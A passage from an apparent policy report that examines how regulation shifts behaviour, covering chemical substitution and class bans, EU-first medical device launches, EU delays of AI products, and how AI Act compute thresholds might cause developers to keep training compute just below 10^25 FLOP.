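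Several large substitutions clearly helped. American refiners replaced the lead in petrol partly with MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks into groundwater. Yet average blood lead in young American children fell by more than 90% between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, mainly because refiners stopped adding lead to petrol. Lead does lasting damage to children's brains, so the gain far outweighed the harm from MTBE.

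During the phase-out of CFCs, refrigerants that destroy the ozone layer, companies eventually replaced many of them with HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. *Grouping strategies* cites this as an example of shifting the burden to a different hazard. But the main CFC in refrigerators warms the climate more than seven times as much per kilogram as the HFC that replaced it, and ozone over most of the world should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040, according to a UN assessment.

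Other replacements had better safety data from the start. DINCH, which softens plastic, has replaced phthalates in some uses. Several phthalates interfere with hormones. EFSA's tolerable intake for DINCH is 20 times its figure for the phthalate DEHP. *The Exposure Status of Environmental Chemicals in South Korea* reports that levels of two DEHP breakdown products in adults' urine fell by 54% over four survey rounds. Such a fall is more encouraging when regulators have assessed the replacement.

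Sometimes it is best not to replace a chemical. California's old fire standard tested sofa foam against a small open flame, and manufacturers usually passed by adding flame retardants. In 2013 the state adopted a test based on smouldering cigarettes, which manufacturers could pass with suitable fabrics and linings, and many stopped adding the chemicals.

### Restricting a whole class

A class-based restriction covers a group of related chemicals, so a company can't comply by switching to another member of the group. The EU adopted one for bisphenols in food-contact materials in December 2024. It bans BPA and other bisphenols, including BPS, that EU law classifies as hazardous to health in certain ways. For most products the transition period ended on July 20, 2026, though some can linings have until January 2028. The ban depends on each bisphenol's classification, so BPF could still be an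 alternative, since it was unclassified when the EU adopted the ban.

The proposed PFAS restriction defines the class by chemical structure. *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (Halleux, 2026) explains that the restriction covers more than 10,000 substances, including ones that nobody sells yet. Most bans would begin after 18 months, with exemptions of 5 or 12 years for uses that have no ready alternative. Toxicity data exist for fewer than 50 PFAS, so building a full case against each one would take regulators a very long time.

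The main objection to regulating these chemicals as a class is that they can differ greatly. LexBlog reports that Germany's government wants a more differentiated approach and separate treatment for fluoropolymers. Supporters argue that these large molecules enter the body much less easily than PFOA. But factories have used PFOA and GenX to make fluoropolymers, so production can pollute even if the finished product is safe.

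A class restriction also takes time. Five countries submitted the PFAS proposal in January 2023, and the consultation drew more than 5,600 comments (de la Flor Tejero, *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, 2026). The EU chemicals agency's socio-economic committee completed the agency's evaluation by adopting its final opinion on November 19, 2026 (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*). The European Commission must now draft the law, which officials expect in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). The auditors note that no other new PFAS restriction has begun under the EU's chemicals law since the 2023 proposal.

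Narrower rules have meanwhile continued to take effect. *EU packaging regulation enters into force* (Houba, 2026) reports that limits on PFAS in food packaging have applied since August. The EU has also added a group of long-chain PFAS to its list of persistent pollutants, according to *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (Générations Futures, 2026).

A ban on a class of chemicals blocks only replacements that belong to the class. A ban on all bisphenols would have stopped the move from BPA to BPS, and a ban on all PFAS would have stopped the move to GenX. But a ban on all brominated flame retardants would not have kept TDCPP out of sofas, because TDCPP contains chlorine instead of bromine.

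The PFAS proposal exempts the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides. Separate laws cover these products, and some pesticide rules reward lower risk. But some of the exempt pesticides break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which Halleux describes as the substance that environmental monitoring detects most often. The acid's concentration in water could therefore keep rising even if the restriction eliminates most other uses of PFAS. In June 2026 the EU agency's risk committee recommended classifying the acid as toxic to reproduction.

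## Comparing countries: where products are launched first

The EU's proposed PFAS restriction would not stop companies from selling the same products in other countries. A company can also take advantage of differences between national rules without giving up any market, by launching first where approval is quickest. When rules determine the order in which a company brings a product to different countries (launch sequencing), the result is a temporary form of relocation. The rules change who uses the product first, even though the product may be the same everywhere.

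Launch sequencing need not change what engineers work on, as redirection does, but it can affect design because companies plan their evidence around the first regulator they will face. Suppose one regulator asks whether a heart implant works as intended, and another asks for proof that patients benefit. If the maker only has to show that the implant works, it can run a small trial, start selling and improve the implant as surgeons report problems. If it has to prove that patients benefit, it must settle the design before a large trial and keep it fixed until the trial ends. Citron, the critic of slow device approval, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that it was not unusual for patients abroad to get the second or third generation of a product before the FDA approved the first.

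### Devices launched first in Europe

Under the EU's old device rules, private organizations called notified bodies granted the CE mark, which allows a device to be sold throughout the EU. They checked whether a high-risk device was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also wanted evidence that the device was effective, often from a large randomized trial.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) tracks 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The FDA also approved 206 of them, and 129 of those reached the EU first. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives the median gap as 36.3 months for devices that needed a new premarket approval and one month for those on the 510(k) route.

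Two earlier studies reviewed in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) found similar gaps. The US lagged by an average of about three years for 46 high-risk devices in one study and 3.5 years for 23 devices in the other. The paper also describes 105 products on the 510(k) route for which the FDA asked for no new clinical data, and the US cleared 65 of these before the EU did. Europe's lead therefore seems to have come mainly from the FDA's demand for trials, rather than from slow American paperwork in general. The figures are rough, though, because consultancies produced both sets of lags and one had to estimate some of the European dates.

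The gap also varied between kinds of device. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found gaps of three to seven years among 27 European heart devices. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2019) found a gap of only ten months for coronary stents, small tubes that hold the heart's arteries open.

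In Grennan and Town's data, European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average between 2004 and 2013, and American doctors from 11. Of the stents sold in the EU, 81% never reached the US, but they made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. Only 20% of the stents sold exclusively in the EU had published trials, with an average of 280 patients, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents, with an average of 1,313. Many makers evidently met only the EU's lower standard of evidence. But they might have designed the same stents under stricter rules, or judged that American sales would not repay the cost of a trial.

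### The safety of early launches

Hwang and colleagues found safety alerts or recalls for 27% of the 232 devices that reached the EU first, compared with 14% of the 77 that reached the US first. After adjusting for differences such as device type and company size, they estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

The 232 devices include 103 that the FDA had not approved at all, so the products being compared differ in more than launch order. Companies may also have chosen Europe for the devices they were least sure of. In that case the early launch did not make the devices more dangerous, but European patients still received more of the dangerous ones.

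Patients can also die while waiting for a product to be approved. From 2007, European doctors could replace a heart valve through a blood vessel instead of by open-heart surgery. The FDA did not approve such a valve until November 2011. Citron cites a trial in which the death rate within a year was 20 percentage points lower with the new valve than with standard care.

Grennan and Town weighed earlier access to stents against better information about them. When a stent was undergoing an American trial, European hospitals gradually used it more, and their use became less erratic. Neither change occurred with stents that had no American trial. The most likely explanation is that European doctors learned from trials that American rules required. In the researchers' model, cutting American testing to the European level would have lowered the benefit of stents in the EU by 6.4%. The total benefit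 was greatest when trials lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required, a length statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Writing for LSE, Grennan and Town said this supported the EU's move to stricter rules, but they advised caution in applying the result beyond stents.

### Surveys since the EU tightened its rules

Before the change, companies preferred Europe. In the 2010 survey by Makower and colleagues, 75% of the 204 manufacturers rated their experience of European approval as very good or excellent, compared with 16% for the FDA. Kramer and colleagues point out that trade associations for device makers and venture capital investors paid for that survey. According to MedCity News, a Northwestern University survey of 350 professionals found that two-thirds of small American firms sought European approval first, while 4% started in the United States.

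The EU's 2017 device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires more evidence for high-risk devices. MedTech Europe, a trade association, asked 138 device makers where they preferred to seek first approval before and after the change (*IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024*, 2024). Among large companies, the share choosing the EU fell from 72% to 39%, and the share choosing the US rose from 14% to 44%. Among small companies, the EU's share fell less, from 77% to 58%, perhaps because fewer of them can afford to launch overseas.

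An American survey found a similar pattern. Johnson, McCaney and colleagues report in *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU* that 89% of companies planned to prioritize US approval. The university centre UCLA Biodesign surveyed more than 100 executives, and the consultancy BCG helped design the study. The summary names no outside sponsor. It also mentions Brexit, pressure on European prices and improvements at the FDA, so the EU regulation is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

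The industry bodies BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH surveyed 245 manufacturers, mostly German, for *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025). Of these, 40% no longer placed innovations on the EU market because of the rules. Just over half of that group launched them elsewhere, most often in the US, and the others may have abandoned or postponed their products. Companies moved research less often than launches, with fewer than a fifth shifting any of it out of the EU. The four bodies said they wanted evidence to support a revision of the rules.

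The European Commission funded a survey with less obvious bias, though companies still chose whether to answer. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports that 73 of 152 device makers had stopped supplying some products to the EU since 2021. Of those 73, 46 said that a product's revenue did not justify the cost of getting it approved again. These withdrawals involve old devices, so they are weak evidence of where companies launch new ones.

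The industry surveys show the same direction of change, but they measure preferences, and MedTech Europe asked companies to recall what they had preferred years earlier. A study of actual approval dates, like the one by Hwang and colleagues, would be much better evidence. It should start soon, because the Commission proposed simplifying the device rules on December 16, 2025, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*.

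### AI products delayed or withheld in the EU

AI developers don't need a regulator's permission to launch most chatbots, so a delayed launch usually reflects legal risk or unfinished compliance work. Three EU laws matter here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law whose requirements for the largest platforms include letting rivals' products work with their own. The AI Act regulates AI directly, and its heaviest duties for models begin at a compute threshold.

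The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) links Apple's delays to the DMA, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR, laws that news reports often conflate. The table distinguishes between these laws in the same way for six well-known cases.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Company's stated reason | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators | GDPR |
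| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Irish regulator's request not to train on users' posts | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Withheld | Unpredictable regulation | GDPR |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | No detailed reason | AI Act, according to Taylor Wessing |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Risk to privacy and security from sharing features with rivals | DMA |
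| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Extra work to protect conversations when sharing the feature | DMA |

Only one of the six cases involves the AI Act. That delay lasted about a month, and the Act's first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025.

A company's stated reason is weak evidence by itself, because blaming a law can help get it changed. Apple (2025) wrote that the DMA was forcing it to make "concerning changes" to its products in Europe. Fortune (2025) reported a Commission spokesman's reply that nothing in the law requires companies to lower their privacy or security standards.

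Comparing Apple's products with each other is a better test. In October 2024, people in the EU could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac set to American English, but not on an iPhone. The DMA's platform duties applied to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's. The company, feature and date were the same, so translation or a staff shortage can hardly explain the difference. The law clearly affected Apple's decision, though Apple may have delayed the iPhone version partly to put pressure on regulators.

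Meta's case suggests that enforcement can matter as much as the wording of a law. Axios reported in July 2024 that Meta still planned to offer its image-reading model in Britain, where privacy law is nearly identical to the EU's, because it saw less uncertainty there. Meta later released Llama 4 with similar limits on developers based in the EU.

Other delays are harder to attribute to a law. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* includes Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. They launched in the United States in May 2024 and reached eight EU countries in March 2025, but Google introduced them gradually elsewhere too. European users missed the worst early errors, such as advice to put glue on pizza. Like American patients waiting for a European device, they could benefit because other people had already found the problems.

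Many products launched in the EU without delay, including OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, the text version of its GPT-4o in May 2024 and Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 also launched there without delay, on August 5 and 7, 2025, days after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. These are five simultaneous releases, compared with six delayed or withheld ones, but the ratio means little because both lists are incomplete.

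The simultaneous releases were mainly models and chatbots, while most of the delayed products were built into phones, social networks or other services with many existing users. The built-in products raise more questions about personal data and access for rivals, which the GDPR and the DMA cover.

### Vetted access and government testing

Developers can also stage a release by choosing the first users individually. In February 2023 Meta offered its original LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. In March 2024 OpenAI limited Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second sample, to a small group of partners because of the danger of misuse. Neither company was responding to differences between countries' laws. A study that dated a launch from the first vetted user's access would therefore measure something different from one that dated it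 from general release.

Government testing can delay a launch everywhere. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. If such a review held up a model's worldwide launch by a month, the model would still launch in America and Europe on the same date, so comparing the two dates would not reveal the delay. The same would be true of a compulsory American review unless the developer launched abroad first.

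Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### What a good comparison would need

A researcher could list every release by each major developer, including minor updates that nobody wrote about, and record the launch dates in the US, the EU and a third place such as Britain. Enforcement begins in August 2026, so the researcher could compare launch gaps before and after that date, using the same method that Rogers used for reclassified devices. Suppose the gap between a developer's US and EU launches grows from 5 days to 40 for its general-purpose models, and from 5 days to 25 for its narrower tools, which the model rules do not cover. The estimated effect of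 enforcement is then an added delay of 35 − 20 = 15 days.

Matching releases by company and date would reduce the influence of differences in size, strategy and technology. The comparison would still have to allow for preparation, since developers knew the date years in advance and had already been subject to the duties for a year. The GDPR is harder to study this way because it has applied since 2018, before any of these products existed.

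If a product has not reached the EU by the end of the study, the researcher should record that its wait has lasted at least until then, because leaving it out would make delays look shorter. Medical statisticians do the same for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

Comparing only launch dates would also miss changes to the product. Meta AI launched in the EU in March 2025, 18 months after its US launch, but it offered only text chat, without the image features available in the US, and Meta had not trained it on European users' data.

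## Compute thresholds in AI law and the record of trained models

Meta changed what it offered Europeans after it had built its assistant. A developer could also respond to the AI Act earlier, by training a model with less compute to stay below the Act's threshold. Researchers could therefore look for models bunched just below the threshold, as they looked for bunching among French firms.

### The limits in December 2026

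| Rule | Limit in FLOP | Status | Main duties above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Applies since August 2025 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Applies since August 2025 | The above, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework from large developers |
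| New York | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus registration of large developers |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government on training and safety tests |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore presents systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The notification can be due before training starts, because developers plan their computing budgets before then. The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply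 while the Commission decides. A model above the threshold also loses the exemptions available to some open-source models.

The Commission chose the 10^23 threshold because training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually capable model below it can still be general-purpose. A developer therefore gains less certainty by stopping just short of 10^23 than by stopping just short of 10^25.

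California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's law originally set a threshold for training cost as well as compute, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes a second threshold in New York's law, based on revenue. Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only those with yearly revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. A third state law, in Illinois, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

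President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold of 10^26, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The first model known to have passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). There is therefore almost no record to show whether the order's general threshold changed anyone's plans.

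### What crossing a limit costs

The cost of crossing, F in the model of stopping at a limit, varies between developers. A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities and guards them against theft has little to add, while a newcomer has to hire people to do both. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the 10^25 limit at tens of millions of euros. A €2 million compliance cost would add 10% to a €20 million training run, which might matter to a small company, but a developer spending a billion euros would hardly notice it.

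Penalties for a company that crosses a compute threshold and ignores the resulting duties vary widely by jurisdiction. New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Chip Dispatch reports. The EU can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The EU threshold is therefore more likely to affect model design, because it is ten times lower and the fines can be much larger.

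The European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. This resembles the FDA's power to treat an amplifier as a hearing aid because of how the maker advertises it. If developers expect the Commission to use its power, they gain less from stopping at 9 × 10^24.

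They may not expect it. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, includes a duty to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. In April 2026, the Commission's public answers about the Act described the power to designate models but named none that it had designated. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had already given the criteria for designation low priority for the year. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated a model since.

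### Calculating a model's training compute

In the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, N counts only the parameters that are active for each token. In a dense model, that is all of them. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only part of the network, so N is much smaller than the total number of parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

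- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the EU compute limit and Llama 3.1 almost four times the limit. The DeepSeek-V3 estimate depends heavily on the choice of N. Using the model's total of 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly put it far over the limit. The Commission's guidelines define the formula with total parameters, but they offer it only for dense models, where total and active parameters are the same.

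A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One example in the guidelines is a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on hardware with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilization, its training compute comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under both methods, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, or training the teacher model in distillation does not count. An operation on low-precision numbers counts as much as any other, so switching to lower precision doesn't reduce the total.

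The European Commission treats every version that a company builds from the same large initial training run as one model, so the company can't stay below the 10^25 limit by splitting its training into stages and renaming each result. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible for the result only if it adds more than a third of the original compute.

The single-model rule also creates a temporarily exempt category based on age. Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and a new release built on one of them may keep the later deadline. Until then, developers have some reason to keep improving old models instead of training new ones.

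Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A company could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.1 × 10^25. Companies could use this margin to under-report compute, much as some French firms under-reported their employees. Developers must document their assumptions, so a deliberate underestimate carries more risk than an error on a French tax form did.

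### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. It also listed 22 models that were probably below that threshold but couldn't be confidently excluded.

Epoch AI's most reliable estimates of training compute use the parameters and training data, or the hardware and training time, that a developer has disclosed. Many developers disclose neither, so Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across tests.

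Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25. Both models were below the EU limit, but their estimates were above it.

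The number of models above the limit should rise quickly because the limit is fixed while computing budgets grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, they forecast 45 to 148, with a median of 81.

They start with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models in one size range received roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth of their size. Since each of the larger models also used about ten times as much compute, each range had about the same number of models.

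Epoch AI used a different method and projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, though its two alternative scenarios gave 10 and 80. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models that is less complete for smaller models. They also count new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built from it, DeepSeek-R1, count as one.

Neither forecast shows how regulation affects the number of models. Kumar and Manning note that the rules could make companies less willing to release models above a limit, which would make their figures too high. Because they fitted their forecast to years before the EU's duties began, it is closer to a prediction of what would happen without the law. A count below the forecast would in principle be evidence that companies had responded to the law, but the range of 103 to 306 models is so wide that it could hide a very large response.

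### Do models bunch below the limit?

Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models. Sorting them by successive doublings of compute gives this distribution:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Above 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |

Six of the nine models in the first row have compute estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the limit. If developers were stopping at the limit, there should be a gap in this range, where the cost of exceeding it would have been easiest to avoid.

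This is weak evidence that the law has no effect, because the list dates from before the duties applied. Several of the six models even appeared before the Act was published in July 2024. Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection, dates from November 2023, weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Two others came from Huawei and Saudi Aramco, whose main markets are outside the EU. And because Epoch AI was looking for models above the limit, the list can't show whether models cluster below it.

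Any future cluster of models at the threshold may also arise because developers and legislators both like round numbers. Inflection-2's developer reported using about 10^25 FLOP, a figure it chose when no law was in place. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP would also fall outside the presumption, which applies only above that figure.

In theory, some bunching is still likely. An AI model's performance improves slowly with compute, so a developer that wanted to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would lose very little by stopping at 1.0 × 10^25. The bunching would probably come mostly from smaller companies paying for compliance for the first time.

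Developers might not stop at the compute limit for long. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for leading models. At that rate, a developer whose ideal model is just over the limit today will want one twice as large in about six months. Stopping at the limit would then delay the developer's first regulated model rather than keep its models small permanently.

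### How to test for it

A good test could use difference-in-differences, as Rogers did for reclassified medical devices, to compare developers the law affects with those it does not. A researcher could take all models within a factor of two of the limit, from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and calculate the share below the limit. Suppose that once the law applies, this share rises from 50% to 75% among developers that sell in the EU, and from 50% to 60% among those that don't. The estimated effect of the law is then 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points.

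American export controls complicate the obvious comparison with developers that release models only in China, because they limit which chips those developers can buy. A lack of chips would also keep their models small, so changes in the controls could look like an effect of European law or hide one. American companies that avoid the EU would be a better comparison group if there were enough of them.

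A comparison among companies that do sell in the EU may be more promising. A developer that already has one model above 10^25 can reuse the staff and procedures it has paid for, so compliance for another such model costs it less than compliance for a first one costs a newcomer. If the law causes bunching, newcomers should bunch more. New York's revenue threshold allows another comparison, because developers with revenue just below $500 million have fewer duties at 10^26 than those just above. But those companies would also have a reason to limit their reported revenue, and few companies of that size train models so large.

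The small number of models is a serious problem for all these designs. Suppose 20 models are within a factor of two of the limit and that, without the law, each would be equally likely to fall on either side. Chance alone would put 14 or more below the limit about 6% of the time, and 15 or more about 2% of the time. A researcher would want to see at least 15 below the limit before ruling out chance, so about half of the ten models expected to exceed the limit would have to stay below it.

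Measurement error makes a response to the limit harder to detect. If estimates put 30% of the models on the wrong side of the limit, a true split of 15 and 5 will look on average like 12 and 8, which chance produces about a quarter of the time. Detecting the same response would then take about 100 models near the limit instead of about 15. The 30% figure is probably too low for models whose compute is known only from test scores, since those estimates are typically wrong by more than the factor of two that defines which models are near the limit.

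Estimates of compute from test scores have another flaw, which more models would not fix. Suppose a company responds to the law by using better data and methods to make a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25. A researcher working from its scores will estimate 2 × 10^25 and wrongly record the model as over the limit. The method therefore misses the developers that avoided the limit most successfully.

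The remedy is to use only models whose developers disclose either parameter and token counts or chip-hours. The sample is then smaller and perhaps unrepresentative, because a company that has stopped just below a limit may not want to publish the calculation. The Commission is better placed than outside researchers, because developers above the limit must report their compute to two significant figures and explain how they estimated it. Developers below the limit must monitor their compute but do not have to notify anyone, so the Commission would need to ask them for the same information. It could then also look for the French pattern, in which reported figures bunch but actual ones do not.

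A statement of intent, like DJI's about its Japanese drone, would establish a company's motive, which none of these comparisons can do. It would not show what the company did with the compute it saved.

### Should the limit move to 10^26?

Parts of the AI industry have asked the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, the American figure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had also urged an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission, which can change the number without a new law, had not committed to doing so.

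The strongest argument for raising the threshold is that the Act's heaviest duties were meant for the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the EU's voluntary safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But of the 25 models for which Epoch AI had estimates in mid-2025, only Grok-3 and probably Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and nearly every other leading model of the time.

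Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would at least help researchers test whether the law causes bunching. If it does, any excess of models just below 10^25 should fade, and a new excess should appear just below 10^26. Few other explanations would predict both changes, although 10^26 is also a round number, so bunching there could have another cause.

Another objection is that compute is the wrong measure, wherever the threshold is set. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones, and developers can add abilities after the main training run with little extra compute. DeepSeek-V3 supports this argument, since DeepSeek reported that the model performed comparably to leading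 models such as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took more than ten times as much compute to train.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is still the best single measure for an initial filter. A developer knows it before training begins, others can check it, and it rises with capability on average. They would use it to decide which models regulators should examine, and base the choice of safety measures on tests of what each model can do. In its guidelines, the Commission similarly calls compute an "imperfect proxy" that developers can estimate fairly easily.

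Hooker's criticism is stronger against a limit that alone determines which rules apply to a model than against one that only triggers further review. The EU's limit is somewhere between the two, because a developer above it can contest the model's status and the Commission can designate models below it. But if the Commission rarely designates any, the heavier duties won't apply to a capable model with low training compute, and developers will gain more by keeping training compute below the limit.

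Hooker also recommended limits that adjust as models change. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. Companies would also find it harder to keep models just below this threshold, because a company planning a training run would not know how large its competitors' next models would be, and so would not know which duties it would have when training finished.

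## Efficiency, distillation and post-training: testing whether regulation is the cause

Counting models near 10^25 FLOP would miss developers that learn to do more with less compute and never approach the limit. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that a compute limit may steer developers from transformers, the compute-intensive design behind most language models, to designs that need fewer operations. They also describe a worse possibility, in which developers stop training at the limit and release models with errors that further training would have removed.

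They present this as a risk but give no cases of it. If regulation is pushing developers towards efficiency, training compute should fall, or grow more slowly, around the time a rule starts. Training compute for some models should stop near the limit. The change should also be larger among developers the rule affects than among those it doesn't.

The timing makes it unlikely that regulation prompted the efficient designs. One of the lawyers' examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed like a transformer after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. DeepMind published it in February 2024, less than three months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, so the research probably began before the agreement. Mixture-of-experts language models date from 2017, and the modern form of distillation dates from 2015. A law could still have encouraged developers to adopt these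 methods faster.

### Why developers want small models anyway

A model's size affects the cost of each use. Producing one token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, so a popular model can use more compute serving customers than it did in training. The table compares two hypothetical models that each produce 60 trillion tokens for customers. They should perform about equally well, according to a scaling formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022.

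| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Compute in service (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| Total (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

The smaller model costs more to train but is cheaper overall, because a model with fewer parameters costs less to run. A developer thinking only of costs would choose it, but one trying to stay below the EU limit would choose the larger model, which uses less training compute. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a larger model can stay below the limit if it is trained on less data.

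Real developers have trained small models on far more data than in the example. The European Commission describes a model with only 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is about 3,000 times as much data as the DeepMind researchers' rule of thumb, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, would suggest. The extra data took the model past the EU's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission published that limit only afterwards, so the developer wasn't ignoring it, but the case shows how strong demand for small models is even when regulation isn't encouraging them.

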